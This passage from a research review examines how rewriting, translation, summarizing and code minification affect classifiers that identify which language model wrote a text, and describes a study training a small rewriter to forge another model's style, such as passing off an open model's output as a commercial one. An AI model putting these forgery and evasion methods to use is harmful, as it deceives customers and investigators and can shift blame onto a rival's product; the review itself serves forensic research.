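| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

(The paper gives the chat models' original score as 97.8% here and 97.1% elsewhere.)

All of these classifiers were trained on rewritten text, so their scores show how much information about the source model remains after rewriting, but not whether a classifier trained on replies that had not been rewritten would find it.

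The translation result is the most surprising, since hardly a word of the English text remains. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning plays a larger part than exact word choice in identifying the source, but this may overstate the role of meaning. A translator often renders the same English phrase in the same way, so a favourite opening like "Certainly" can become a Chinese opening that is just as recognizable, like the fixed substitutes described above. The translator also keeps the order of the points and the relative length of the reply, and will probably keep the headings and lists unless told otherwise. The base models had less layout to preserve, and their scores fell further.

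Content still matters, since Tao and colleagues' classifier could usually identify the model from a caption's keywords alone. The structure of a text's reasoning may also survive. Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, report that a classifier using this structure beat a conventional one by up to 27 percentage points on texts that had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back.

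Summarizing lowers accuracy the most because a one-paragraph summary loses the lists and headings, along with much of the detail that distinguishes one model's reply from another's. Accuracy on the chat models fell by almost 40 points to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times the chance level, so even the main points of a reply contain some information about which model wrote it.

### Classifiers trained only on originals

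Classifiers trained only on unparaphrased text do much worse. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023), the broadest test of paraphrasing, used seven collections of writing, including news articles, scientific abstracts, Yelp reviews and Reddit posts. Each text had seven versions: the human original and continuations of its first 30 words by six language models from 2022 and 2023, among them ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers trained classifiers on half of the texts. They put the other half through four rewriters, three times in succession, and tested whether the classifiers could identify the original author.

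Two of the rewriters were ChatGPT and PaLM 2 themselves, and the others were specialist paraphrasers. Pegasus rewrites one sentence at a time. DIPPER, which Krishna and colleagues built to test detectors that tell AI text from human text, rewrites whole paragraphs.

DIPPER is an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues trained on foreign novels with more than one English translation. Two translators' versions of a paragraph have the same meaning but different wording. The researchers matched the versions sentence by sentence, shuffled the sentences of one and trained the model to produce the other from them. They labelled each of the 6.3 million pairs with two numbers describing how much the versions differed, and these became DIPPER's two settings. Lexical diversity controls how many words change, so a setting of 20 replaces roughly 20% of them. Order diversity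 controls how much the content moves around. Both settings run from 0 to 100 in steps of 20.

Krishna and colleagues tested how the paraphraser's settings affect DetectGPT, a program that distinguishes AI text from human text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the texts written by GPT-2 XL, an older model. Paraphrasing at the mildest setting, a lexical diversity of 20, lowered the rate to 28.7%, which was more than half of the drop seen at the strongest setting. Raising lexical diversity to 60 lowered the rate to 8.7%, and adding an order diversity of 60 lowered it to 4.6%.

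Tripto and colleagues ran DIPPER with both of its settings at 60. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the seven collections for two of their classifiers. One is BERT, a neural network that takes account of word order, and the other uses weighted word counts. Guessing would score about 0.14.

| Rewriter | BERT, one pass | BERT, three passes | Word counts, one pass | Word counts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
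| None (original text) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Pegasus | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| DIPPER | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

BERT's score fell by more than half after ChatGPT paraphrased the text once. Pegasus did the least harm, probably because it paraphrases each sentence separately and so can't merge sentences or reorganize a paragraph.

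BERT was the better classifier on original text, but it lost its advantage after ChatGPT or DIPPER rewrote the text. Tripto and colleagues also compared the paraphrases with the originals and found that style had changed much more than content. This fits the pattern in the table, because word counts reflect what a text mentions as well as how it is phrased, so paraphrasing removes less of the information they capture. A high score on unaltered text is therefore a poor guide to which classifier will perform best after rewriting.

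The kind of writing also mattered, and Tripto and colleagues conclude that formal writing suffers less. The results with PaLM 2 as the rewriter support this conclusion, since BERT's score fell less on scientific abstracts (from 0.77 to 0.55) than on Reddit opinion posts (from 0.82 to 0.38). But when ChatGPT did the rewriting, BERT scored even lower on news articles (down from 0.72 to 0.26) than on the opinion posts (down from 0.82 to 0.32).

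### Light edits, polishing and translation

People often change a text less than a full paraphrase would. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, compared several degrees of rewriting. They collected 90,000 texts by 20 models, half in English and half in Chinese, and trained classifiers to name the model that wrote each one. Their own classifier, FDLLM, which adapts an existing 7-billion-parameter language model, correctly identified the source of 96.6% of the unaltered texts. LM-D, the best earlier method they compared, identified 74.6%, and random guessing would identify 5%.

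For the lightest edit, they had a language model replace the three or five rarest words in a text with synonyms. For heavier edits, they had GPT-4.1 polish the text or translate it into another language. The table shows how often each classifier trained on unedited text then named the wrong model.

| Alteration | FDLLM, English | FDLLM, Chinese | LM-D, English | LM-D, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
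| Three synonyms | 3.1% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| Five synonyms | 3.3% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 48.9% |
| Polishing | 29.7% | 25.3% | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Translation | 66.6% | 52.1% | 86.6% | 90.1% |

Swapping synonyms hardly affected FDLLM, partly because Fu and colleagues replaced only rare words. A model's fingerprint lies largely in how often it uses common words and stock phrases, so a person who tries to disguise a text by changing a few striking words is likely to leave most of the evidence in place.

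Synonym swaps probably explain little of LM-D's high error rate on the altered Chinese texts. LM-D got about a quarter of all texts wrong before anyone altered them, and going from three synonyms to five added almost no errors. Some of its errors on polished texts must also reflect this initial error rate. FDLLM made very few mistakes on the originals, so its results show more clearly how much damage the alterations did.

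Polishing raised FDLLM's error rate to between a quarter and a third. GPT-4.1 also shortened the texts as it polished them, by an average of 57 tokens in English and 16 in Chinese. Translation did about twice as much damage. Training on rewrites makes the greatest difference with translated text. Sun and colleagues' rewrite-trained classifier correctly identified the source of 91.8% of the translated chat replies, whereas FDLLM did so for only a third of the English texts after translation. The two studies used different models, and FDLLM had to choose among 20 candidates instead of five, so training doesn't account for the whole gap. Fu and colleagues had trained FDLLM on both languages, so unfamiliarity with the language doesn't explain the gap either. FDLLM had learned how each of the 20 models writes Chinese, but GPT-4.1 had written the Chinese in the translated texts.

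The damage also varied between source models. After translation, the F1 score fell by 90% for DeepSeek's texts and by 29% for an older Claude Haiku model's. Fu and colleagues translated only 600 texts, or about 30 per model, so the ranking of models could easily change in a larger test.

### When a model rewrites its own text

In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) had seven open models write news articles from headlines and trained classifiers to tell the models apart from one another and from human journalists. They then asked each model to rewrite its own articles. Their own classifier's F1 score fell from 0.997 to 0.871, a much smaller loss than in Tripto and colleagues' tests.

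Ko and colleagues repeated the test on the same collection with more classifiers. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 89.9% to 79.5%. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classifier that learns to separate AI from human text and to name the model at the same time. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.0%. The accuracy of Ko and colleagues' own classifier fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%.

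These scores are encouraging for one practical case, where a user keeps asking the same chatbot to "try again" or "make this smoother". They are little evidence about disguise, because somebody who wants to hide the source would use a different model. When a model rewrites its own text, it replaces some of its habitual phrases with others that are just as habitual, so the condition behind the data-processing inequality doesn't hold.

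### Repeated paraphrasing

Repeated paraphrasing might remove whatever fingerprint survives the first paraphrase, and in the worked example it does so quickly. After a second pass by the same rewriter, each phrase occurs in 7.0% of A's texts and 6.1% of B's, and three phrases together favour A by only 1.6 to 1. With further passes, both rates approach 6.2%, a figure that depends only on how often the rewriter keeps and inserts the phrase. The phrase then carries no information about whether A or B wrote the original.

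Real texts lose their fingerprint more slowly than the example suggests. In Tripto and colleagues' test, BERT's score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after ChatGPT's first paraphrase, but only to 0.31 after the second and 0.29 after the third. The example assumes that a phrase is no more likely to survive the second pass than the first. In practice, ChatGPT will probably leave alone whatever it left alone before, and a text it has already reworded needs fewer changes. Each pass is also supposed to keep the content the same. DIPPER's later passes lowered BERT's score more, from 0.38 to 0.33 and then 0.29. Its settings require a certain amount of change on each pass, whether or not the text needs it.

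Paraphrasing a text repeatedly can lose some of its content. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased passages five times with DIPPER and asked people to rate the results on a five-point scale. After the first pass, 70% of the passages got one of the top two ratings for preserving the content, and after the fifth, 61% did. The ratings for grammar and general quality stayed high, at 88% and 89%. When a small chat model, Llama 2 7B, did the paraphrasing, the share with high ratings for content fell from 92% to 80%. A spammer may not mind this loss, but a student or journalist would have to check each version.

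Zha, Min and Shanu measured the same kind of drift in *PADBen* (2025). They had a small Qwen model paraphrase human texts ten times and compared each version with the original, using a neural network that represents meaning as a list of numbers. The distance from the original rose from 0.085 after two passes to 0.134 after ten. In a separate experiment, texts that GPT-4o wrote from scratch to express the same meaning as a human text were 0.195 away from it. Even after ten paraphrases, a text thus seems to stay closer to its original than a new text on the same subject would be, which leaves some of the original content for a classifier to use.

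### Whose text is it?

A model that rewrites a text leaves traces of its own style, and if that model is one of the candidates, a classifier may attribute the text to it instead of the original author. Tripto and colleagues found that BERT attributed most of the texts it got wrong to ChatGPT after one pass by ChatGPT, and to PaLM 2 after one pass by PaLM 2. BERT's errors on DIPPER's paraphrases were spread more evenly over the other authors, because DIPPER wasn't a candidate.

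When ChatGPT has reworded an entire text, it is debatable whether "ChatGPT" is a wrong answer. Tripto and colleagues scored the classifier BERT both ways. On news articles paraphrased once by ChatGPT, BERT scored 0.26 when the original author counted as correct and 0.65 when ChatGPT did. On opinion posts, the scores were 0.32 and 0.75. Much of BERT's apparent failure therefore came from identifying the last model to reword the text instead of the original author.

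Whether a classifier should identify the original author or the paraphraser depends on the case. Tripto and colleagues suggest that the original author should keep the credit when ideas are at stake, as in a plagiarism dispute, but that the paraphraser has a better claim when style is at stake. An investigator who wants to know which company's model produced the instructions in a harmful document would be misled by the name of a model that only edited the English. A publisher who wants to know whether a particular chatbot was used on a manuscript might be satisfied with either name.

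However, a classifier can't be relied on to name the model that rewrote a text. La Cava and Tagarelli also had each of their seven models revise articles by human journalists, and counted the revising model as the correct answer. The best F1 score was 0.286. When the models continued a human text instead of revising it, the best score was 0.148, about what guessing among eight candidates would give. Modarres and colleagues' classifier also did poorly when a model had rewritten a given passage.

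The type of rewriting probably explains part of the difference. A revision can leave many of the journalist's sentences almost intact, whereas Tripto and colleagues asked for a full paraphrase. The choice of candidate models also matters. Tripto and colleagues included models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which were trained mainly to continue text and wrote rougher prose than ChatGPT. Any fluent, tidy paraphrase would therefore have looked more like ChatGPT's work than theirs. La Cava and Tagarelli's seven models were all chat models of similar quality, so tidiness alone would not have identified any one of them. Current chatbots are more like La Cava and Tagarelli's models than those Tripto and colleagues used.

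Zha and colleagues provide further evidence that a rewriter's traces last while the original author's fade, although their benchmark tests only AI-or-human detection and so bears only indirectly on identifying the model. They gave single sentences to eleven detectors. The best, RADAR, which its makers had trained against a paraphrasing model, separated human sentences from AI-written ones with an AUROC of 0.79. This was almost unchanged, at 0.80, after the AI-written sentences had gone through three rounds of AI paraphrasing. But when a model had paraphrased both kinds of sentence once, RADAR's AUROC for telling which were originally human fell to 0.63.

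RADAR was unusually robust. For Fast-DetectGPT, another detector, three rounds of paraphrasing lowered the AUROC against human sentences from 0.67 to 0.57. But even RADAR couldn't distinguish AI sentences paraphrased once from those paraphrased three times; its AUROC was 0.51, about chance. Scores might be higher throughout for longer texts, since single sentences give any detector little evidence.

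## Rewriting one model's text to pass for another's

Generic rewriting often makes a classifier attribute a text to the wrong model, but the person doing the rewriting can't choose which one. Someone selling a cheap model's output as an expensive model's, or trying to blame a rival's product for a harmful text, needs the classifier to pick a specific model. Yuan and colleagues tested how often targeted rewriting achieves this. Their best rewriter, which had only 4 billion parameters, succeeded 60.8% of the time.

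### Summaries by four models

The researchers used summaries so that every model would cover the same material. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini summarized the same news articles, scientific papers, chat dialogues and how-to guides under the same prompt. The rewriter had to attempt all 12 pairings of a source model with a different target model for each of 200 test documents of each kind, or about 9,600 rewrites in total.

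Yuan and colleagues split the documents into two non-overlapping sets. They used the attacker's set to build a stand-in classifier and develop the rewriter against it. The other set supplied the test documents and the training data for the classifiers that scored the results.

Four classifiers scored each kind of document, three of them neural networks and one based on weighted word counts. To succeed, a rewriter therefore had to change traits that other classifiers, trained on other documents, had also learned to use, rather than exploit a quirk of the one classifier it had practised on.

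Their average accuracy on unmodified summaries was 85.9%, lower than the 97.1% Sun and colleagues achieved on open-ended chat replies. The difference fits Modarres and colleagues' finding that text contains fewer clues to which model wrote it when the model works from supplied material.

### What chance alone would produce

With four candidates, random guessing leads away from the source 75% of the time (source evasion) and to the chosen target 25% of the time (target success). Yuan and colleagues averaged both rates over the 12 pairs, the test documents and the four classifiers. A rewriter that removed every trace of the source and added no trace of the target would get the same 75% and 25% on average, even if the classifier favoured one name. The classifier would then give each name with some fixed probability *q*, whichever models were the source and the target. Each model is the target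 in three of the 12 pairs and the source in another three, so

target success = [*q*(Gemini) + *q*(Claude) + *q*(Grok) + *q*(GPT)] / 4 = 1/4,

and source evasion is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The rates for every single pair would match these averages only if the names fell evenly on all four models.

A rewriter that ignores the target can't do much better than 25%. DIPPER, Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser, produced one paraphrase of each summary, which Yuan and colleagues scored against all three possible targets. When a classifier attributes a paraphrase to the wrong model, that model is always one of the three targets. DIPPER's target success rate is therefore exactly a third of its source evasion rate and cannot exceed 33.3%. A rewriter that hits the target in more than a third of its evasions is steering the text toward that target.

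### Hiding the source versus reaching the target

To build their rewriter, Yuan and colleagues first had a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, write several versions of each summary. They used the stand-in classifier to pick the version that had moved furthest towards the target, then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on the selected versions. The trained rewriter takes only a summary and the names of the source and target models, and produces one rewrite without using a classifier.

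The table compares it with earlier methods. TinyStyler is a released program that imitates a style from samples, here 16 of the target's summaries. In the planning method, the same small model, without the special training, rewrites each summary by following a written plan of the target's style. The first two rows and the last column follow from the arithmetic above.

| Rewriter | Source evasion | Target success | Evasions that hit the target |
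|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified summaries) | 14.1% | 4.7% | 33% |
| One that leaves no signal | 75.0% | 25.0% | 33% |
| DIPPER | 61.3% | 20.4% | 33% |
| TinyStyler | 65.7% | 23.0% | 35% |
| Small model with a plan | 75.2% | 33.1% | 44% |
| Larger model with search | 80.8% | 50.7% | 63% |
| Trained small model | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |

Neither DIPPER nor TinyStyler fully hid which model wrote the original text. After DIPPER's paraphrase, the classifiers still identified the true source 38.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Unlike DIPPER, TinyStyler had samples of the target model's writing to imitate. Yet when the classifiers misidentified the source, they chose the target hardly more often for TinyStyler's rewrites than for DIPPER's.

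The last row and the planning method differ by 10.5 points on source evasion but by 27.7 points on target success. Evasion counts every wrong answer equally, so a method that scrambles the fingerprint can score close to one that replaces it. The planning method's 75.2% evasion is almost exactly the no-signal figure, but its target success shows that it also moved some summaries toward the target model.

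The trained rewriter's result of 85.7% means that the classifiers named the true source only 14.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The rewritten summaries thus led the classifiers away from the model that wrote them.

The stand-in classifier's feedback alone wasn't enough. Yuan and colleagues trained two other small models by trial and error, rewarding them when the stand-in rated the target as the likely author but giving them no examples from the search. Both had a target success of 24% to 25%, about the same as chance.

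On news, where the trained rewriter did best, its target success averaged 70.2% across the four classifiers, ranging from 61.0% to 78.1%. The stand-in classifier had the same design as one of the four, RoBERTa, but the average is still 68.1% without RoBERTa. The word-count classifier, which works quite differently, attributed 65.3% of the rewrites to the target model. Classifiers with different designs and training documents evidently learn much the same traits, so a forger can practise on one and succeed against another.

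### Did the rewrites stay true to the documents?

A rewriter could change which model the classifier names by changing what the summary reports, but that would be a poor disguise. Yuan and colleagues checked for this with two programs that score how well a text agrees with a document. On AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1, the trained rewriter scored 0.659, while the larger model scored 0.667 with the planning method and 0.658 when imitating five examples. On MiniCheck, which tests whether the document supports each claim, the trained rewriter did slightly worse than both (0.623 against 0.645 and 0.660). The result barely changed when they compared only rewrites with similar faithfulness scores. The trained rewriter's target success was 60.6% or 61.6%, depending on the program, and the planning method's was about 33%.

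The trained rewriter did worse on a stricter check. The researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compare 720 rewritten news summaries from each method with the original articles. It judged 37.1% of the trained rewriter's summaries free of serious errors, compared with 75.4% of the larger model's.

The accepted rewrites fooled the classifiers as often as the rest (70.6%, against 69.3% for all 720), so the errors weren't what made the forgeries work. But a forger usually needs a summary that is both accurate and attributed to the right model. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of rewrites that met both conditions:

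| Rewriter | Accepted by the AI judge | Target success among those | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained small model | 37.1% | 70.6% | 26% |
| Larger model with search | 75.4% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Larger model imitating five examples | 63.0% | 37.6% | 24% |

By this standard, the larger model is better at forgery, and the trained small model barely beats the method that imitates five examples. Nobody has compared the judge's decisions with human ones or read the rewrites, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The ranking still matters for anyone who takes 70.2% as the rate of usable forgeries.

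The small model makes errors because it isn't given the article and so can't check what it adds. In its news rewrites, 49% of the sentences were absent from the original summary, compared with 16% for the larger model.

One accepted rewrite began as a Grok summary, which reported in two long sentences that Manchester United would give trials to two teenage players, one of them known for a 40-yard free kick. The rewriter, aiming to imitate Gemini, produced four shorter sentences and left out the free kick. Three of the four classifiers attributed the rewrite to Gemini and one to Grok. Gemini's own summary of the article also got three votes for Gemini and one for Grok, so the votes did not distinguish the forgery from a real Gemini summary.

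Length accounts for part of the effect. When Yuan and colleagues truncated every news rewrite that was longer than the summary it replaced, the trained rewriter's target success fell from 70.2% to 58.6%. Truncation also removes whatever the rewriter had put at the end, so some of the drop may come from the missing words rather than from length.

### Easy and hard targets

Rewritten summaries can't be expected to pass as the target model's work more often than the target's own summaries do, so classifier accuracy on unmodified summaries gives a rough upper limit for target success. The trained rewriter came fairly close to that limit on three of the four kinds of document.

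| Documents | Accuracy on unmodified summaries | Source evasion | Target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.2% |
| How-to guides | 84.5% | 89.8% | 67.4% |
| Chat dialogues | 75.9% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Scientific papers | 96.6% | 75.6% | 47.2% |

The exception is scientific papers, where the models' summaries were also the easiest to tell apart. Most of the difficulty there came from rewrites meant to pass for Claude's, which succeeded 70% of the time on news but only 5% on papers. Across all four kinds of document, these rewrites averaged 39.7% success, compared with 64.1% to 70.3% for the other three targets.

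The rewriter was much better at disguising Claude's summaries than at imitating them. Judging by the RoBERTa classifier, it failed to pass for the target model on 147 of 600 papers when it started from a Claude summary, and on 579 of 600 when the target was Claude.

The trait may be layout. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Claude's summary of a physics paper has a heading and a numbered list with bullet points, while Gemini's is plain prose. The researchers developed the search on news alone and reused it for the other kinds of document. If Claude writes plainer summaries of news than of papers, the rewriter would have had little chance to learn the style it needed. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

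The rewriter's version of that physics summary also shows that a rewrite can hide its source without passing for its target. To imitate Gemini, the rewriter removed Claude's layout and halved the length, but three classifiers attributed the result to GPT and the fourth to Grok. Such misses were common. Of the 1,167 rewrites of paper summaries that RoBERTa did not attribute to their target, it attributed 651 to a third model and 516 to the source, so more than half of these failures still hid the source from it.

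The choice of target explained 82.6% of the variation in success across the 12 pairs, far more than the choice of source. Yet the largest share of the total variation, 53.4%, came from particular combinations of pair and document type, such as Claude with scientific papers. A success rate measured on news is therefore weak evidence of how the same forger would do on other material, even with the same two models.

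### Passing off an open model as a commercial one

A dishonest reseller would probably start from an open model, which anyone can download and run, and charge for a commercial one. Yuan and colleagues tested this case on news summaries written by Gemma 4 26B. The targets were the four commercial models, and the classifiers had Gemma as a fifth candidate. If the classifiers spread their labels evenly across the five candidates, source evasion would be 80% and target success 20%.

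The best prompting method reached only 25.4% evasion and 14.7% target success. It used Gemma to rewrite Gemma's own summaries, so these low rates agree with the small losses that La Cava and Tagarelli found when models rewrote their own articles. After further training on Gemma's summaries, the small rewriter reached 93.3% evasion and 68.3% target success. A 9-billion-parameter rewriter built on a Qwen model did about as well, with 66.7% target success, so the result doesn't depend on the rewriter being related to Gemma.

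The disguise costs little. Yuan and colleagues estimate that generating a thousand summaries with Gemma costs $0.38 on rented hardware, and that rewriting them on a cheap graphics card adds about one cent. Claude Sonnet would charge $3.51 for the same number. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the rewriter, and the study's targets were commercial models cheaper than Sonnet. The customer would also get worse summaries, since rewriting lowered their AlignScore from 0.674 to 0.550.

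### Adding a candidate, and the attacker's answer

Adding the fifth candidate was a useful defence against a forger who hadn't prepared for it. Yuan and colleagues kept the news rewrites of the four commercial models' summaries unchanged and scored them with classifiers that had the extra label.

| Added candidate | Small rewriter (4B) | 9B rewriter | 9B rewriter after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
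| None | 70.2% | 61.1% | 73.5% |
| Human | 70.4% | 62.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 48.0% | 29.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41.4% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

Giving the classifier a "human" label made almost no difference, but when it was given an open model's label, it assigned many rewrites to that model instead of the target. The rewriter was itself an open model, based on Qwen, yet the classifier assigned more of its output to the Gemma label than to the Qwen label. The rewriter's own fingerprint therefore can't fully explain the result. Open models may share habits that the commercial ones lack, which would lead the classifier to assign one open model's text to another.

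However, the attacker could reverse the defender's gain by training on more examples, without access to the new classifiers. Yuan and colleagues trained the 9B rewriter further on a mix of the original examples and new ones that started from Gemma's summaries. Its target success against the classifiers with a Gemma label rose from 19.0% to 69.3%. It did just as well against those with a Qwen label, although neither the further training nor the stand-in classifier had included that label.

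### How far the result carries

All of this evidence comes from summaries. The models had the same facts to report, so the rewriter mostly had to imitate differences in wording, emphasis and layout. Open-ended answers from different models also differ in content, which a faithful rewriter can't change, so they might be harder to forge. But they are also longer, which gives the rewriter more room to add features typical of the target model. Only a test could show whether they are harder to forge overall.

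The attacker also knew which model had written each text and had hundreds of summaries of the same documents by that model and the one being imitated. Such summaries are easy to get from commercial models but not from a private one. The main test had only four candidate models, and the results with a fifth suggest that a longer list would make imitation harder, at least at first.

Yuan and colleagues trained each version of the rewriter once, so their margin of error for the 60.8%, about half a percentage point, accounts for the choice of test documents but not for variation between training runs. The comparison between the small and the 9B rewriter is especially uncertain because the small one also trained for nearly three times as many steps in one stage.

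Finally, all the scoring classifiers had been trained on unmodified summaries. Training on paraphrases let Sun and colleagues' classifier keep 91% accuracy on paraphrased replies, and training on forgeries might help similarly. Yuan and colleagues didn't try this, so their results apply only to classifiers trained on unmodified text.

### Why people are harder to imitate than models

Tests of AI imitations of human writers usually use authorship verification, which checks whether the same person wrote two texts. The result can be no, whereas a closed-set classifier always assigns a text to one of its candidates.

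Asking a chatbot to imitate someone's writing works badly against authorship verification methods. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another person's text in that style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods mostly rejected the rewritten texts, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. The results from one method, AdHominem, were often close to undecided.

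Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than texts by other people. On emails, one method's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations, in relative terms. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the writers they copied. Zeng and Nini suggest that the neural methods may have been detecting machine-like prose in general, as well as the absence of the imitated writer's habits.

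Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In Gupta and Ishihara's test on product reviews, five of the six models succeeded at most 3% of the time. The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 32.5% of the time, in large part because it copied text, with about 700 exact sentence matches for each version of the prompt.

Purpose-built methods do better. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods of rewriting other people's fan fiction to pass as the work of five prolific authors. One inferred an author's style from retrieved samples before rewriting, and the other used a small model trained to restore style to a paraphrase. Success against a single verification program ranged from 11% to 78%, depending on the author and the method. The retrieval method averaged 50% with one model and 55% with a larger one from the same company. On the same collection, the best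 method for only hiding an author succeeded 83% of the time, so evasion works more often than imitation for text by people, as it does for text by models.

These attacks were designed for imitation, but Alperin and colleagues didn't tune them against the verifier or a stand-in for it. Their printed examples also suggest that the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. In one, papers that "weren't important" became papers that "were just fine". In *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, Liu, Agarwal and May (2024) first tuned a rewriter on examples of a style and then optimized its output. It outperformed earlier methods at rewriting texts in a given author's style when few samples were available, but they tested style transfer, not whether the rewritten texts would deceive an investigator.

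Prompting was also the weaker approach in Yuan and colleagues' study, where its average target success never exceeded 33.1%. A forger has more material to work with when imitating a model than when imitating a private person. A company's model will summarize as many documents as the forger pays for, including those the source model has already summarized. A private person has left a limited number of emails and never rewrote someone else's.

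A forger also benefits when the classifier is closed-set, meaning that it must choose from a fixed list of candidates. The imitation then only has to resemble the target more than it resembles the other candidates, so a mediocre likeness can succeed, whereas a verification method would require a close match to the target. That would explain why the unprepared rewriter succeeded so much less often when Yuan and colleagues added a label for an open model, which gave the classifiers a better match for prose that had never looked much like the target's.

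## Code after reformatting, renaming and minifying

Bisztray and colleagues' classifier picked the right one of five models for 95.4% of C programs, but those programs were unaltered. People often alter code for reasons other than disguise. Web developers shrink JavaScript files so that pages load faster, and many programmers use tools that format every file the same way. These tools can change a lot because comments, layout and most names don't affect what a program does. The same changes remove some of the traits that distinguish one model's code from another's.

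### What distinguishes one model's code from another's

Some of these traits are on the surface. Models differ in how many comments (notes in ordinary language for human readers) they write, where they put them and how they phrase them. The names of variables and functions are almost a free choice, as is much of the layout, such as blank lines and the position of brackets.

Other traits lie in how the program works, such as its control flow (the order in which its steps run, including loops, conditions and early exits) and its data flow (how values pass from one variable to another). For example, one program might collect prices in a list and then add them up, while another keeps a running total. Models also differ in which ready-made functions they call.

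*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these traits in four models' solutions to the same algorithm exercises. Claude used longer names and ChatGPT shorter ones. ChatGPT's programs tended to be the longest and Qwen's the shortest. In Java, where the usual naming style is `totalPrice`, DeepSeek and Qwen more often used the `total_price` style. ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments and put more of them at the ends of lines, whereas DeepSeek and Claude nearly always put comments on their own lines.

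The researchers also checked which parts of a program most influenced their classifier. In one exercise, the most influential parts were explicit conditions for Claude, calls to `pop` for DeepSeek, calls to `sum` for Qwen and variable names such as `next_num` for GPT. One exercise is weak evidence, but it shows how models can differ even when their programs do the same job.

The classifier was more accurate on hard exercises than on easy ones in five of the six categories. In mathematics and logic, for example, it identified the source of 90.0% of solutions to hard exercises and 85.4% of those to easy ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that an easy exercise often has a standard solution, which every model gives.

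### One function before and after

Here is a short JavaScript function, invented for illustration, that adds up the prices of the items in stock:

```
// Add up the prices of the items in stock
function totalPrice(items) {
  let runningTotal = 0;
  for (const item of items) {
    if (item.inStock) {
      runningTotal += item.price;
    }
  }
  return runningTotal;
}
```

Minifying deletes the comment and the layout:

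```
function totalPrice(items){let runningTotal=0;for(const item of items){if(item.inStock){runningTotal+=item.price}}return runningTotal}
```

Mangling then shortens the names:

```
function totalPrice(t){let n=0;for(const e of t){if(e.inStock){n+=e.price}}return n}
```

Three of the original names remain. By default, Terser, a common tool for both jobs, keeps the names of functions and variables that other files might use, such as `totalPrice`. It also keeps property names, such as `inStock` and `price`, because according to its documentation, renaming them can break the program. If the user specifies that the file is a self-contained module, Terser also shortens names like `totalPrice`. The names of built-in functions and most of the text that a program displays or sends stay the same.

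The loop, the condition and the running total also survive. Another model might have selected the items in stock first and then added up their prices, which after mangling would look like this:

```
function totalPrice(t){return t.filter(t=>t.inStock).reduce((t,n)=>t+n.price,0)}
```

The two versions are still easy to tell apart. But Terser can also compress code, which changes some of its structure. It can turn the condition in the first version into `e.inStock&&(n+=e.price)`, merge neighbouring declarations, move the contents of a small function to the place that calls it and delete code that never runs. If code from two models differs only in such details, it will look more alike after compression.

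Obfuscation is meant to make code hard to read. JavaScript Obfuscator, a widely used tool, replaces names with cryptic ones, moves the program's text strings into an encoded list and inserts useless code. A deobfuscator reverses some of this and assigns readable names, but it can't recover deleted comments.

A mangler gives every program the same kind of one-letter names and, unlike a paraphrasing model, adds no characteristic phrases of its own. A classifier trained on mangled code can learn to disregard these names. But if a classifier trained only on unmangled code has learned to associate short names with ChatGPT, it may attribute any mangled program to ChatGPT.

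### Comments as a signal

Bisztray and colleagues built their collection of C programs from 300 task templates, such as sorting a list of a given length or sending a message to a given server. They filled in different values to get 4,000 tasks and gave each task to eight models. After removing duplicates and programs that didn't compile, they had 32,000 programs. Neither of their two tests included all eight models. One used five models from different companies, and the other used only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which their best classifier told apart 97.6% of the time.

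The researchers then deleted the comments and trained new classifiers on the remaining code. In the five-model test, the accuracy of the neural network BERT fell from 92.7% to 85.5%, so its error rate about doubled. In the two-model test, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Deleting comments removes some of the differences between models. For example, when asked for a program that prints one sentence, GPT-4o explained both of its main lines in comments, while GPT-4.1 wrote none.

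Even without comments, BERT's accuracy was far above the 20% expected from guessing among five models. Bisztray and colleagues didn't repeat the test with their best classifier, so how much it depended on comments is unclear.

Guo and colleagues found an effect of similar size with other models and more languages. They had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve 2,869 exercises from LeetCode, a practice site for programming job interviews, in C, Go, Java and Python. Each model solved every exercise twice in each language, once told to include comments and once told to leave them out. After unusable answers were removed, 91,804 programs remained. The classifier named the right model for 98.4% of the programs with comments and 92.7% of those without, so it made between four and five times as many errors on programs without comments.

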